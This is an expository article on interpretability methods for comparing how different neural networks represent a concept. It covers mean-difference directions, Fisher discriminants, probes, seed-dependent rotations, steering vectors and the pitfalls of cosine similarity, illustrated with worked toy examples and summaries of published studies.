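# Comparing How Neural Networks Represent the Same Concept: Mean Directions and Activation Distributions

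## Concepts, activations and why two networks cannot be compared directly

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A recurring question is whether two networks represent the same concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, in the same way. A researcher who has learned to detect a concept inside one model, or to change the model's behaviour by manipulating it, would like to reuse that work on the next model. The question also bears on the broader one of whether networks that learn separately come to represent the world in the same way.

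Researchers have two main ways to compare how networks represent a concept, both of which use the networks' internal states, called activations. The more common method reduces the concept to a single direction in each network and compares the directions. The other compares whole distributions of activations, including how widely and in which directions they spread.

### Activations, means and covariance

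A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The list that a layer produces for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. If the activation has d numbers, it is a vector, or a point in a space with d axes, and d is the layer's width. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for every token at every layer, so anyone studying a sentence must choose a layer and then either choose a token or average over the tokens. Most studies of language models use activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its contribution.

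In this literature, a concept is a property that inputs have or lack, and in practice it is defined by a set of labelled examples. For truthfulness, these might be true and false statements. They can't be single words, because truth depends on the whole statement. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) notes that "The earth is flat" is untrue although no single token makes it so. The choice of labels can greatly affect how accurately a concept can be read from a model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62–75% accuracy. Relabelling the stones as "mine" and "yours", with the model unchanged,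 raised accuracy at one middle layer to 99%.

Suppose a researcher runs several hundred true and several hundred false statements through a network and records one activation for each. The activations for each label form a cloud of points. The concept-present cloud has mean μ₁, and the concept-absent cloud has mean μ₀. The mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, is the arrow from μ₀ to μ₁.

The covariance matrix Σ describes how a cloud of activations spreads around its mean μ. It is the d × d average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over all activations h in the cloud. Its diagonal entries are the variances along each axis, and its off-diagonal entries show whether two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The variance along any direction u of length 1 is uᵀΣu. Pooling the covariance matrices of the two labels gives the within-class covariance, Σ_W. The covariance of all the points together also includes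 the gap between the two centres, which Σ_W excludes.

At width 512, the mean difference has 512 entries and Σ_W has 131,328 distinct ones. Comparing only mean differences therefore ignores most of what these two simple statistics describe. Even together, they don't capture more complex structure, such as activations arranged in a ring.

### Two hypotheses

The usual justification for reducing a concept to a direction is the linear representation hypothesis. In its best-known wording, from 2022, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. This is false as a claim about all features. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weaker claim that some features are directions has plenty of support, but success with one concept in one model does not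 guarantee success with another concept or model.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its evidence was that more capable vision models tend to agree on which images lie near one another, and that better language models align more closely with vision models.

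Researchers disagree about how much networks' representations converge. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected similarity scores for inflation caused by network width and depth. They still found agreement between networks about which inputs are close neighbours, but little evidence of agreement about the overall layout. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes this split between local and overall structure. It presents evidence that networks converge at both scales on which inputs are related, but much less on the exact distances between them.

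All of these results concern relations among points inside each network. None of them implies that the coordinates match.

### Why coordinates do not match

The most obvious obstacle is that networks can differ in width. In the experiment below, each activation is a vector of 64 numbers in the smallest language model and 512 in the larger one, so it is impossible to subtract one model's vector from the other's or measure the angle between them.

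Even when two layers have the same width, their activations cannot be compared directly. Suppose a layer produces the activation h and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. If we replace h with Qh, where Q is a rotation, and W with WQᵀ, the next layer computes WQᵀQh, which equals Wh because Qᵀ undoes Q. The activations at that layer change but the network's outputs stay the same. The training objective depends only on outputs, so it has the same value for both versions.

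*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows why the same trick does not work with every invertible matrix in a typical transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It would if layers only multiplied by matrices, even with a matrix that stretches some axes and squashes others. But before reading the residual stream, each block rescales the activation to a fixed length: n(h) = √d · h/‖h‖. A rotation doesn't change ‖h‖, so the next weights can still undo it. A stretch changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, which no fixed matrix can undo. The transformations that still work are essentially a rotation or reflection plus an overall change of scale. Angles within one such network are therefore real properties of the network.

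That argument covers different ways of writing down one network, so it does not show that two separately trained networks differ only by a rotation. The usual training objective for language models determines representations only up to an invertible linear map, so one network's representations could in principle be stretched relative to another's. How much stretching occurs has to be measured.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates count as harmless. If only rotations, reflections and shifts count, distances and angles are both meaningful. If uniform rescaling also counts, angles are still meaningful but absolute distances are not. If every invertible linear map counts, angles are no longer meaningful either, so no conclusion can rest on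 a cosine. Counting more changes as harmless makes it easier to call two networks the same, but that result then tells us less about what they have in common.

### What happens when only the random seed changes

Training begins from random weights and usually presents the data in random order. The random seed is the number that fixes those choices, so comparing two runs that differ only in seed tests how much coordinates depend on chance. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) gave an early visual demonstration in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They repeatedly trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers. The runs produced nearly the same layout of digits but with different coordinates, and the distances between points stayed roughly constant.

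McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, ran a more demanding version on language models. The main test used nine versions of Pythia-70m, a public model with about 70 million parameters, each trained from a different seed. McCann also trained toy networks of about 100,000 parameters to track nested brackets. To compare networks, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a network from one seed, then applied it to the activations of networks from other seeds on the same inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions.

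The score is explained variance, where 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation, and a negative score means worse than that guess. McCann then used the Procrustes method to fit one rotation for each pair of networks at each layer, and scored the rotated activations with the same autoencoder.

| Networks | Width | Score before rotation | Score after rotation |
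|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, shared input and output weights | 64 | below 0 at every internal layer | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Toy, fully independent | 64 | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The rotations were large. By a standard measure of distance between matrices, the Pythia rotations were on average 31.99 from the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. A random rotation would be 32.00 away. McCann concludes that each seed in effect produces a random coordinate system.

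The change in scores after rotation is strong evidence that raw coordinates do not carry over between networks, but the high scores themselves are weaker evidence that the networks match in detail. In the toy networks, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A high score therefore shows that the rotated cloud of activations has about the right overall shape, but individual inputs could still be in the wrong places. A stricter check is whether the same dictionary entries respond to the same inputs. By this measure, the average correlation in Pythia-70m rose from between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, a large gain that still leaves a good deal unexplained.

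One of the experiment's other figures is hard to reconcile with the rest. When McCann trained a separate dictionary on each seed, at least 99% of the entries at intermediate layers had a counterpart in the other dictionary, with an average cosine above 0.9. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) A random rotation should destroy such matches, because among some 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.2. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that dictionaries trained on the same model with different dictionary seeds had only 30% of their features in common. The matching figure may be an artefact of how the dictionaries were initialised, so it is safer not to rely on it.

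"Random" is also slightly too strong, because individual coordinates carry a trace of shared meaning across models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired each unit (one coordinate of the activation) in one language model with its best-correlated unit in another. The average correlation on fresh sentences was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, and in a separate comparison across seeds it grew during training. Even for two models that differed only in seed, the correlation on the original axes was only 0.30, and in general the best rotation did far better than the original axes. The shared meaning is therefore far too weak to justify comparing two activations entry by entry.

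McCann did not test models above 10 billion parameters. Murphy and Brostow included some models of that size, from different families, and found that a rotation achieves most of what an unrestricted linear map does. Their vectors describe how an activation influences the model's output words, so the result supports the rotation account but does not repeat McCann's experiment.

### Networks A, B and C

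An example with three imaginary networks and one concept illustrates the difficulty. Each network's activations have only two coordinates, and those for both labels have the same covariance within each network. The notation diag(4, 0.25) means a variance of 4 along the first axis, 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between them.

| Network | Concept-absent mean | Concept-present mean | Mean difference Δμ | Covariance of each class |
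|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | diag(4, 0.25) |
| B | (0, 0) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | diag(0.25, 4) |
| C | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | diag(0.25, 4) |

Network B is network A rotated by a quarter turn, which sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x) and preserves all distances and angles. A and B are therefore the same network in different coordinates. But the dot product of their mean differences is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0, the value expected for two unrelated directions. Someone comparing the raw vectors would wrongly conclude that the networks have nothing in common.

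Network C shows the opposite problem. Its mean difference equals A's, so the cosine is 1, but its clouds are long where A's are narrow. The centres are √5 ≈ 2.24 apart in both networks. Along the line joining the centres, A's clouds have a variance of (4 × 4 + 1 × 0.25)/5 = 3.25, while C's have a variance of (4 × 0.25 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1. The two clouds therefore overlap much more along this line in A, so the concept stands out less clearly there than in C.

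No linear change of coordinates removes the difference. A rotation or reflection that gives A's clouds the shape of C's must swap the two axes, up to sign, so it sends (2, 1) to (±1, ±2), not to (2, 1). Stretching does not help either, because every invertible linear map preserves ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ, the squared gap between the centres measured in units of the spread. This quantity is 5 in A and B but 16.25 in C.

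In *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built a larger version of this puzzle from 99 two-dimensional toy networks. The networks started with identical mean responses to five inputs, but the researchers varied the size and tilt of the clouds around those means, then rotated each network at random. Distances that used only the means could not distinguish the networks. Distances that used only the covariances also failed, because a quarter turn lines up two ellipses that tilt in opposite directions. The researchers recovered the true arrangement only when a single rotation had to fit both the means and the covariances.

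For real networks, nobody knows in advance whether a pair resembles A and B or A and C. After accounting for harmless changes of coordinates, a comparison has to determine whether the concept lies in the same place in both networks and, separately, whether its examples vary in the same way.

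## Reducing a concept to a single direction

Most comparisons between networks begin by computing one vector for the concept in each network. Several formulas can compute this vector, and they often give different results from the same labelled activations. A mismatch between two networks' concept vectors may therefore come from the choice of formula rather than from a difference between the networks.

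### From labelled activations to a direction

The simplest method is to take the mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. Researchers often use this vector for steering, where they add it to a network's activations to change its behaviour, and then call it a steering vector. If the examples come in matched pairs, such as the same question answered "Yes" and "No", averaging the differences within pairs gives exactly the same vector.

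Reading a concept means scoring each activation h by its dot product with some direction w, written wᵀh, and treating high scores as a sign that the concept is present. Δμ is one possible choice of w, but the clouds may be wide along it. The Fisher discriminant, from a classical method called linear discriminant analysis (LDA), is the direction that maximises

(wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w),

the squared gap between the two labels' average scores divided by the variance of scores within a label. The solution is w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where ∝ means "proportional to", since only the direction matters. Whitening explains the formula. If we rescale the activations so that their within-class covariance is the identity matrix, every direction is equally noisy, and the best one is simply the line between the rescaled means. Rewriting that score in terms of the original activations gives (Σ_W⁻¹Δμ)ᵀh.

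*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the discriminant and the mean difference are parallel only if Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ_W, meaning that multiplying Δμ by Σ_W changes its length but not its direction. The cosine between them is never below 1/κ, where κ is the ratio of the cloud's largest variance to its smallest. This is a weak guarantee, because when κ is 1,000 it rules out only cosines below 0.001.

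A linear probe is trained to find its direction, usually by logistic regression. This assigns each activation h a probability of containing the concept, 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀh − b)), and adjusts the direction w and the offset b to fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. Been Kim and colleagues named such a direction a "concept activation vector" in 2018. If both clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance, the direction of an unpenalised probe approaches that of the Fisher discriminant as the number of examples grows.

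Real datasets are rarely large enough for that. A language model's activations may have several thousand coordinates, while the researcher has a few hundred examples. The estimated Σ_W then has no inverse, and a probe can separate the training examples perfectly under almost any labelling. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's written reasoning would mention a hint planted in the prompt. AUROC was 1.00 on the training examples in every setting, but only 0.61 to 0.70 on new examples from one set of science questions.

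The standard remedy is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. Along a principal axis of the cloud with variance s, where the mean difference has component δ, the new direction has component δ/(s + λ). When λ is small, this is close to the Fisher discriminant. When λ is much larger than every variance, all the denominators are nearly equal and the direction returns to Δμ.

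*Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) proves both limits, including for data with more dimensions than examples. In that case, as λ shrinks to zero, the direction tends to one along which all training examples with the same label get the same score. This looks like perfect separation on the training data, but the direction may separate new examples poorly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) calls the two extremes the "probe end" and the "mean-difference end", and uses the family to compare reading with steering in several language models.

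### Reading the concept in networks A and C

Network A from the previous section has Δμ = (2, 1), with variances of 4 and 0.25 along its two axes. Dividing each entry by its variance gives the Fisher discriminant, (0.5, 4). Its cosine with Δμ is 5/(2.24 × 4.03) ≈ 0.555, an angle of about 56 degrees. The means differ more along the first axis, but that axis has a small weight in the discriminant because its variance is high.

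To see what this does to reading, suppose the clouds are Gaussian. Take one random example with the concept and one without. The difference between their scores has mean wᵀΔμ and variance 2wᵀΣ_W w. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), with d′ = wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀΣ_W w),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For A, reading along Δμ gives d′ = 5/√16.25 ≈ 1.24, and reading along the discriminant gives d′ = √5 ≈ 2.24. Network C has the same mean difference, but its variances are swapped.

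| Direction | A: cosine with Δμ | A: AUROC | C: cosine with Δμ | C: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher discriminant (λ = 0) | 0.555 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.998 |
| λ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| λ = 10 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Mean difference (λ → ∞) | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.94 |

In A, ranking examples by their projection onto Δμ gets about one pair in five wrong, compared with about one in seventeen for the discriminant. These figures assume the covariance is known exactly. When it is estimated, some regularisation usually helps, and the best λ on new examples is not necessarily close to zero.

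The choice of method also changes how similar the two networks appear. They look identical when compared by mean difference, but their discriminants, (0.5, 4) and (8, 0.25), have a cosine of only about 0.16, which suggests that the networks are almost unrelated.

### Why a good reading direction is not the direction of difference

Δμ describes how activations change, on average, when the concept is present. The discriminant is not a better estimate of that change, because it weights the coordinates so as to detect the concept, and some of those weights may exist only to cancel noise.

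Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave an example with two recording channels. Channel 1 contains the brain signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and channel 2 contains only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1), even though channel 2 contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used the size of the weights to locate the brain activity could operate in the wrong place.

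Their numerical example has class means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in channel 1. Noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), which gives channel 2, uninformative on its own, twice the weight of channel 1. Using both channels instead of channel 1 alone raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92, so the larger weight is not an error.

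Haufe and colleagues distinguish filters, which extract a signal from data, from patterns, which describe how the signal appears in the data. They show how to convert a linear filter into its pattern, which in the two-class case amounts to multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix. Here Σ_W(1, 2)ᵀ = (0.42, 0)ᵀ, which correctly points along channel 1 only. In general, multiplying Σ_W⁻¹Δμ by Σ_W gives back Δμ.

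The mean difference and the discriminant also respond differently to a change of coordinates. Doubling every value on A's first axis doubles the first entry of the mean difference, giving (4, 1), and halves the first entry of the discriminant, giving (0.25, 4). A rotation turns both vectors together, but a map that stretches the space can change them differently, so a researcher has to decide which kind of object to transfer.

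The distinction matters for steering. Adding Δμ to A's concept-absent activations moves their centre to the concept-present centre, (2, 1). If we instead move them along the discriminant until its score changes by the same amount, the centre only reaches about (0.15, 1.23), which is 1.86 units from (2, 1). A probe would now classify the concept as present, even though examples of the concept rarely have activations there. This arithmetic doesn't show how the rest of the network would respond, but it gives a reason to doubt that the best direction for reading a concept is also the best one to add.

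### How far the direction depends on the recipe

Prompt format can greatly affect the direction found for a concept. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and singular–plural pairs, in four language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a few examples of the relation and then a new word to complete. They presented the relations as open-ended questions in English and in another language, and as multiple choice. They then computed function vectors, which are sums of the average outputs of a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens). They chose the heads whose outputs most raised the probability of the right answer when inserted into the model's run on a scrambled prompt.

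The direction of a function vector depended more on the prompt format than on the relation it represented. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts, while vectors for different relations had an average cosine of 0.90 within one type of format.

The effect was visible in the model's output. One test mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translations and tried to steer Llama 3.1 70B towards the antonym of "salty". The vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead promoted the beginnings of French words, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Vectors built from a different set of heads, chosen for giving similar outputs whenever the relation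 was the same, raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively. In general, these vectors depended less on format but steered more weakly when the formats matched.

These results probably overstate the problem for mean differences. A function vector is an average with nothing subtracted, so it keeps everything that prompts in the same format share. If both labels use the same format, the subtraction in Δμ removes much of this shared part.

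*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares mean-difference steering vectors built from different types of prompt. The researchers used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. For each dataset, they built one vector from each of seven prompt types, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. Vectors from the same questions had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across prompt types. With 200 or more examples, repeated samples of one prompt type gave vectors with cosines above 0.99, so small samples don't explain the differences. The choice of token explains part of them, since the researchers recorded some activations at the answer and others just before it. Despite these differences, no prompt type steered clearly better than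 the rest.

The direction also depends on the text used to compute it. Researchers now often ask a language model to write the examples with and without the concept. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, gave two text generators the same instructions for each of six concepts, then computed a mean difference from each generator's text in the same network. The average cosine between the two generators' directions was 0.667. Directions computed from separate halves of one generator's text had a cosine of about 0.95, so sampling noise accounts for little of the difference between generators.

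The average includes one extreme case, "repetition", for which the cosine was −0.248 even though both generators had followed the instructions correctly. For "creativity" it was 0.953. Without "repetition", the average would be 0.85. Six concepts are too few to estimate how often such reversals occur, but a researcher who used different generators for two networks could easily mistake a difference between the generated texts for a difference between the networks.

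The mean difference appears to give a more repeatable direction than a probe. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports the cosine between directions computed from separate halves of the topics in a dataset. For English text in one model, read at the last token, the cosine was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for probe weights. In Hausa the cosines were 0.708 and 0.298, and in Yoruba both were close to zero. The ranking may depend on the layer and on the strength of the probe's penalty, because the experiment did not tune either for the probe's stability.

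Evidence on which formula steers best is mixed. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) measures how well a direction makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. For Arabic, the mean difference scored 88.8, the Fisher discriminant 34.9 and a probe 14.5. The pattern was similar for Czech, but all three scored below 9 for Tibetan. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards joyful film reviews, and a single probe did better than the mean difference, with best joyfulness scores of 3.02 and 1.80 across the strengths they tried. The tasks, models and scales of intervention all differed, so the two results don't show which formula is better in general.

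Vectors built in different ways sometimes steer a model about equally well, but similar effects are poor evidence of similar directions. Nguyen and colleagues built vectors in four ways to make a model acknowledge hints in its reasoning. Two were mean differences, one from the model's own answers and one from templated text. The other two were optimised directly to make certain responses likely. On the dataset where steering worked best in Gemma 3 12B, all four raised the acknowledgement rate by 24 to 28 percentage points, and the two mean differences had a cosine similarity of 0.80. However, a vector from another dataset also worked, even though its direction was not similar to the others.

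One reason is that the effect of a direction depends on the text the model is processing. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how much a small push along a direction v raises the probability of words that express a concept. To a first approximation, the change is a product of three terms:

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

Here J is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the output scores, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for the others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability under the model. The terms measure how strongly the push affects the output, how much room the context leaves for the concept's words, and whether the push raises the scores of those words more than the scores of others.

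Across 50 concepts and four models, the direction that best promoted a concept varied substantially between contexts, and a vector that promoted its concept in one context could suppress it in another. As measured by σ(Jv), mean differences affected the output 26.4% more than probes did. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that strongly affect the output, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Their results support treating detection and steering as separate tasks. They also imply that, even within one network, no fixed vector is the best way to promote a concept in every context.

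### When individual examples disagree

Matched pairs have a mean difference whether or not they differ in similar ways. Suppose half of the pairs differ by (10, 1) and half by (−10, 1). The mean difference is (0, 1), which describes none of the pairs well.

Braun and colleagues tested whether such disagreement explains why steering fails. For each dataset, they computed the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. They added the vector to the model's activations on new questions and measured whether its preference moved towards the target answer. The preference moved away from the target answer on about a third of questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets whose activation differences agreed more in direction.

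*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) shows how much the differences from individual pairs cancel when they are averaged into Δμ. In the most steerable datasets, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as Δμ, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. Because the individual differences average to Δμ, their dot products with Δμ average to ‖Δμ‖². If they all have length r‖Δμ‖, their average cosine with Δμ is 1/r, which is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

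Separation between the two sets of activations along the mean difference, measured by d′, also predicted successful steering. Braun found that even poorly steerable datasets separated without overlap along another direction, the Fisher discriminant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Braun tested the discriminant on the same 1,000 activations used to fit it, and Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than examples, some direction will almost always separate the labels perfectly, whether or not the model represents the concept.

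The link between agreement and steering is a correlation across datasets, measured at one layer of one model and only on multiple-choice questions. Checking agreement before comparing networks is still useful and takes little compute. If agreement is low in either network, Δμ may be an average over several different changes, and its cosine with the other network's vector would be hard to interpret even after a good alignment.

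### Distributions of directions and distributions of activations

Because a probe's direction varies with its training data, some researchers have replaced the single vector with a distribution. Zhao and colleagues proposed an early version, the Gaussian concept subspace. They had a language model write 5,000 examples with each concept and 5,000 without. For each concept, they trained 1,000 probes, each on 1,000 examples drawn at random from each set, and fitted a Gaussian to the probes' weight vectors. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed the coordinates vary independently, so the covariance matrix is diagonal.

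The trained vectors for a concept had cosine similarities of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 with each other. Steering with the average of vectors drawn from near the centre of the Gaussian gave a best joyfulness score of 2.98, about the same as the 3.02 from one probe trained on all the data.

Despite its name, this Gaussian describes uncertainty about the concept's direction, not the distribution of activations. Each point in it is a direction estimated from 2,000 activations. Assuming a diagonal covariance also ties the Gaussian to one coordinate system, because the covariance generally stops being diagonal after a rotation.

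If we estimate the mean difference Δμ from n independent examples of each label, and activations with either label have covariance Σ_W, the estimate has covariance 2Σ_W/n. In network A, activations with the same label have a variance of 4 along the first axis, so with 1,000 examples per label, the estimated mean difference has a variance of 0.008 along that axis. Doubling the number of examples would halve the variance of the estimate, but activations with the same label would still have a variance of 4.

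## What cosine similarity measures and when it misleads

The usual way to compare two concept directions, u and v, is by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is negative when the vectors point in broadly opposite directions, and −1 when they are exactly opposite.

Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, so it compares only their directions. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) use it to choose directions that make a model refuse or comply. They prefer it to distance because distance would count two activations as different even if they differed only in how strongly they express the behaviour. The drawback is that two mean differences can have a cosine of 1 even if one is ten times as long as the other.

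### When two directions share coordinates

A cosine has a clear meaning only if both vectors are in the same coordinate system. The simplest case is two directions from the same layer of one network, such as those for truthfulness and sentiment. Comparing directions from separately trained networks first requires a map between their coordinate systems, which the next section covers.

Even within one network, what cosine similarity means depends on where the researcher records the activations. Attention gives each token a query vector q and a key vector k, and scores pairs of tokens by qᵀk. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by its inverse transpose leaves all these scores unchanged. The cosine between two keys can change, however, so it is not determined by what the network computes, a problem that does not arise in the residual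 stream.

A base model and its fine-tuned version are an intermediate case. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the fine-tuned model starts with the same coordinates, but further training may change them. A researcher can check by running both models on the same inputs and fitting a rotation from the base activations to the fine-tuned ones. If the rotated base activations predict the fine-tuned activations hardly better than the unrotated ones do, a direct comparison is reasonable.

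Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) relied on shared coordinates of this kind in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. Afterward, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20% of harmful requests, up from 10%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25%, up from 13%. For each base model, they computed a safety direction, the mean difference in activations between refusals and compliant answers to 520 harmful prompts. They then projected the change in activations caused by fine-tuning onto this direction.

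In the larger model, activations moved away from refusal in all five layers examined, by 7.08 on average. In the smaller model, they moved away from refusal in some layers and toward it in others, and the average shift was −0.013, although the model's behaviour had worsened by a similar amount. Movement along this one direction therefore does not explain the worse behaviour in both models.

A cosine between the mean differences of the base and fine-tuned models could miss a shift that both labels share. If fine-tuning adds the same vector t to the activations of both labels, the new mean difference is (μ₁ + t) − (μ₀ + t) = Δμ, and the cosine is exactly 1. A high cosine shows that the contrast between the labels kept its direction, but the activations may have moved a long way.

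### Three empathy probes that seem to disagree

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, studied three models of different widths: Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B. The concept was willingness to put someone's needs ahead of an assigned task. Two other language models wrote 50 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair empathic and the other focused on efficiency. Cadile computed a mean difference from 35 pairs in each model and tested it on the other 15. At the best layers, AUROC was 1.00 for Phi-3 and Qwen and 0.996 for Dolphin.

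The probes appeared to disagree on 12 new texts written by Phi-3. Phi-3's own probe correlated at 0.71 with human ratings of empathy, compared with −0.06 for Qwen's and 0.18 for Dolphin's. Cadile concludes that all three models encode empathy, but along different directions.

These figures are correlations between scores given to the same 12 texts, not cosines. The cosine between the raw directions is undefined because they have different numbers of dimensions. It is unclear whether the low correlations are with Phi-3's probe scores or with the human ratings. Cadile describes them as agreement between probes, but reports them beside classification accuracies of 42% and 58%, which would require human labels.

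Mismatched coordinates cannot explain the result, because each probe scored activations from its own model. Rotating a model's coordinates would rotate the probe and the activations together, leaving every score wᵀh unchanged. Two models that differed only by a rotation would therefore have agreed perfectly.

The small sample is a simpler explanation. With 12 texts, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.44 to 0.68, and the interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.23 to 0.91. The probes may also have learned different things from the training texts, which differed in many ways besides empathy. Random directions in Phi-3 had an average AUROC of 0.50 on the test pairs, but the standard deviation was 0.24, and one in twenty scored above 0.857. When the labels are this easy to separate, near-perfect detection is weak evidence of which property a probe has learned.

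### How large a cosine arises by chance

Suppose u is fixed and v is equally likely to point in any direction. If we scale v to length 1 and rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one, the cosine is v's first coordinate. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. At d = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero.

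Real concept vectors do not meet the assumption that all directions are equally likely. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, a property called anisotropy, and any vector estimated from them tends to lean towards the directions of high variance. If two unrelated vectors are random draws with covariance Σ and mean zero, the standard deviation of their cosine is roughly 1/√d_eff, where

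d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. This effective dimension equals d only if the variance is the same in every direction. Suppose that ten of the 4,096 directions share half the variance equally and the rest share the other half. Then d_eff is about 40, and the standard deviation is about 0.16, ten times the value for uniform directions. A cosine of 0.05 would then be unremarkable. A better chance level comes from shuffling the labels and recomputing the vectors, or from an untrained network, as a later section explains.

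### Shared offsets and dominant coordinates

Anisotropy also has an older meaning, which is that the activations of unrelated words have a high average cosine. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) follows earlier work in distinguishing this from uneven variance. The average cosine can be high just because the activations are centered far from the origin. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995 without changing the distance between them. Siu and colleagues describe cosine as independent of the origin. This is true for differences between activations, because a shared offset cancels, but not for the average activations to which they apply it.

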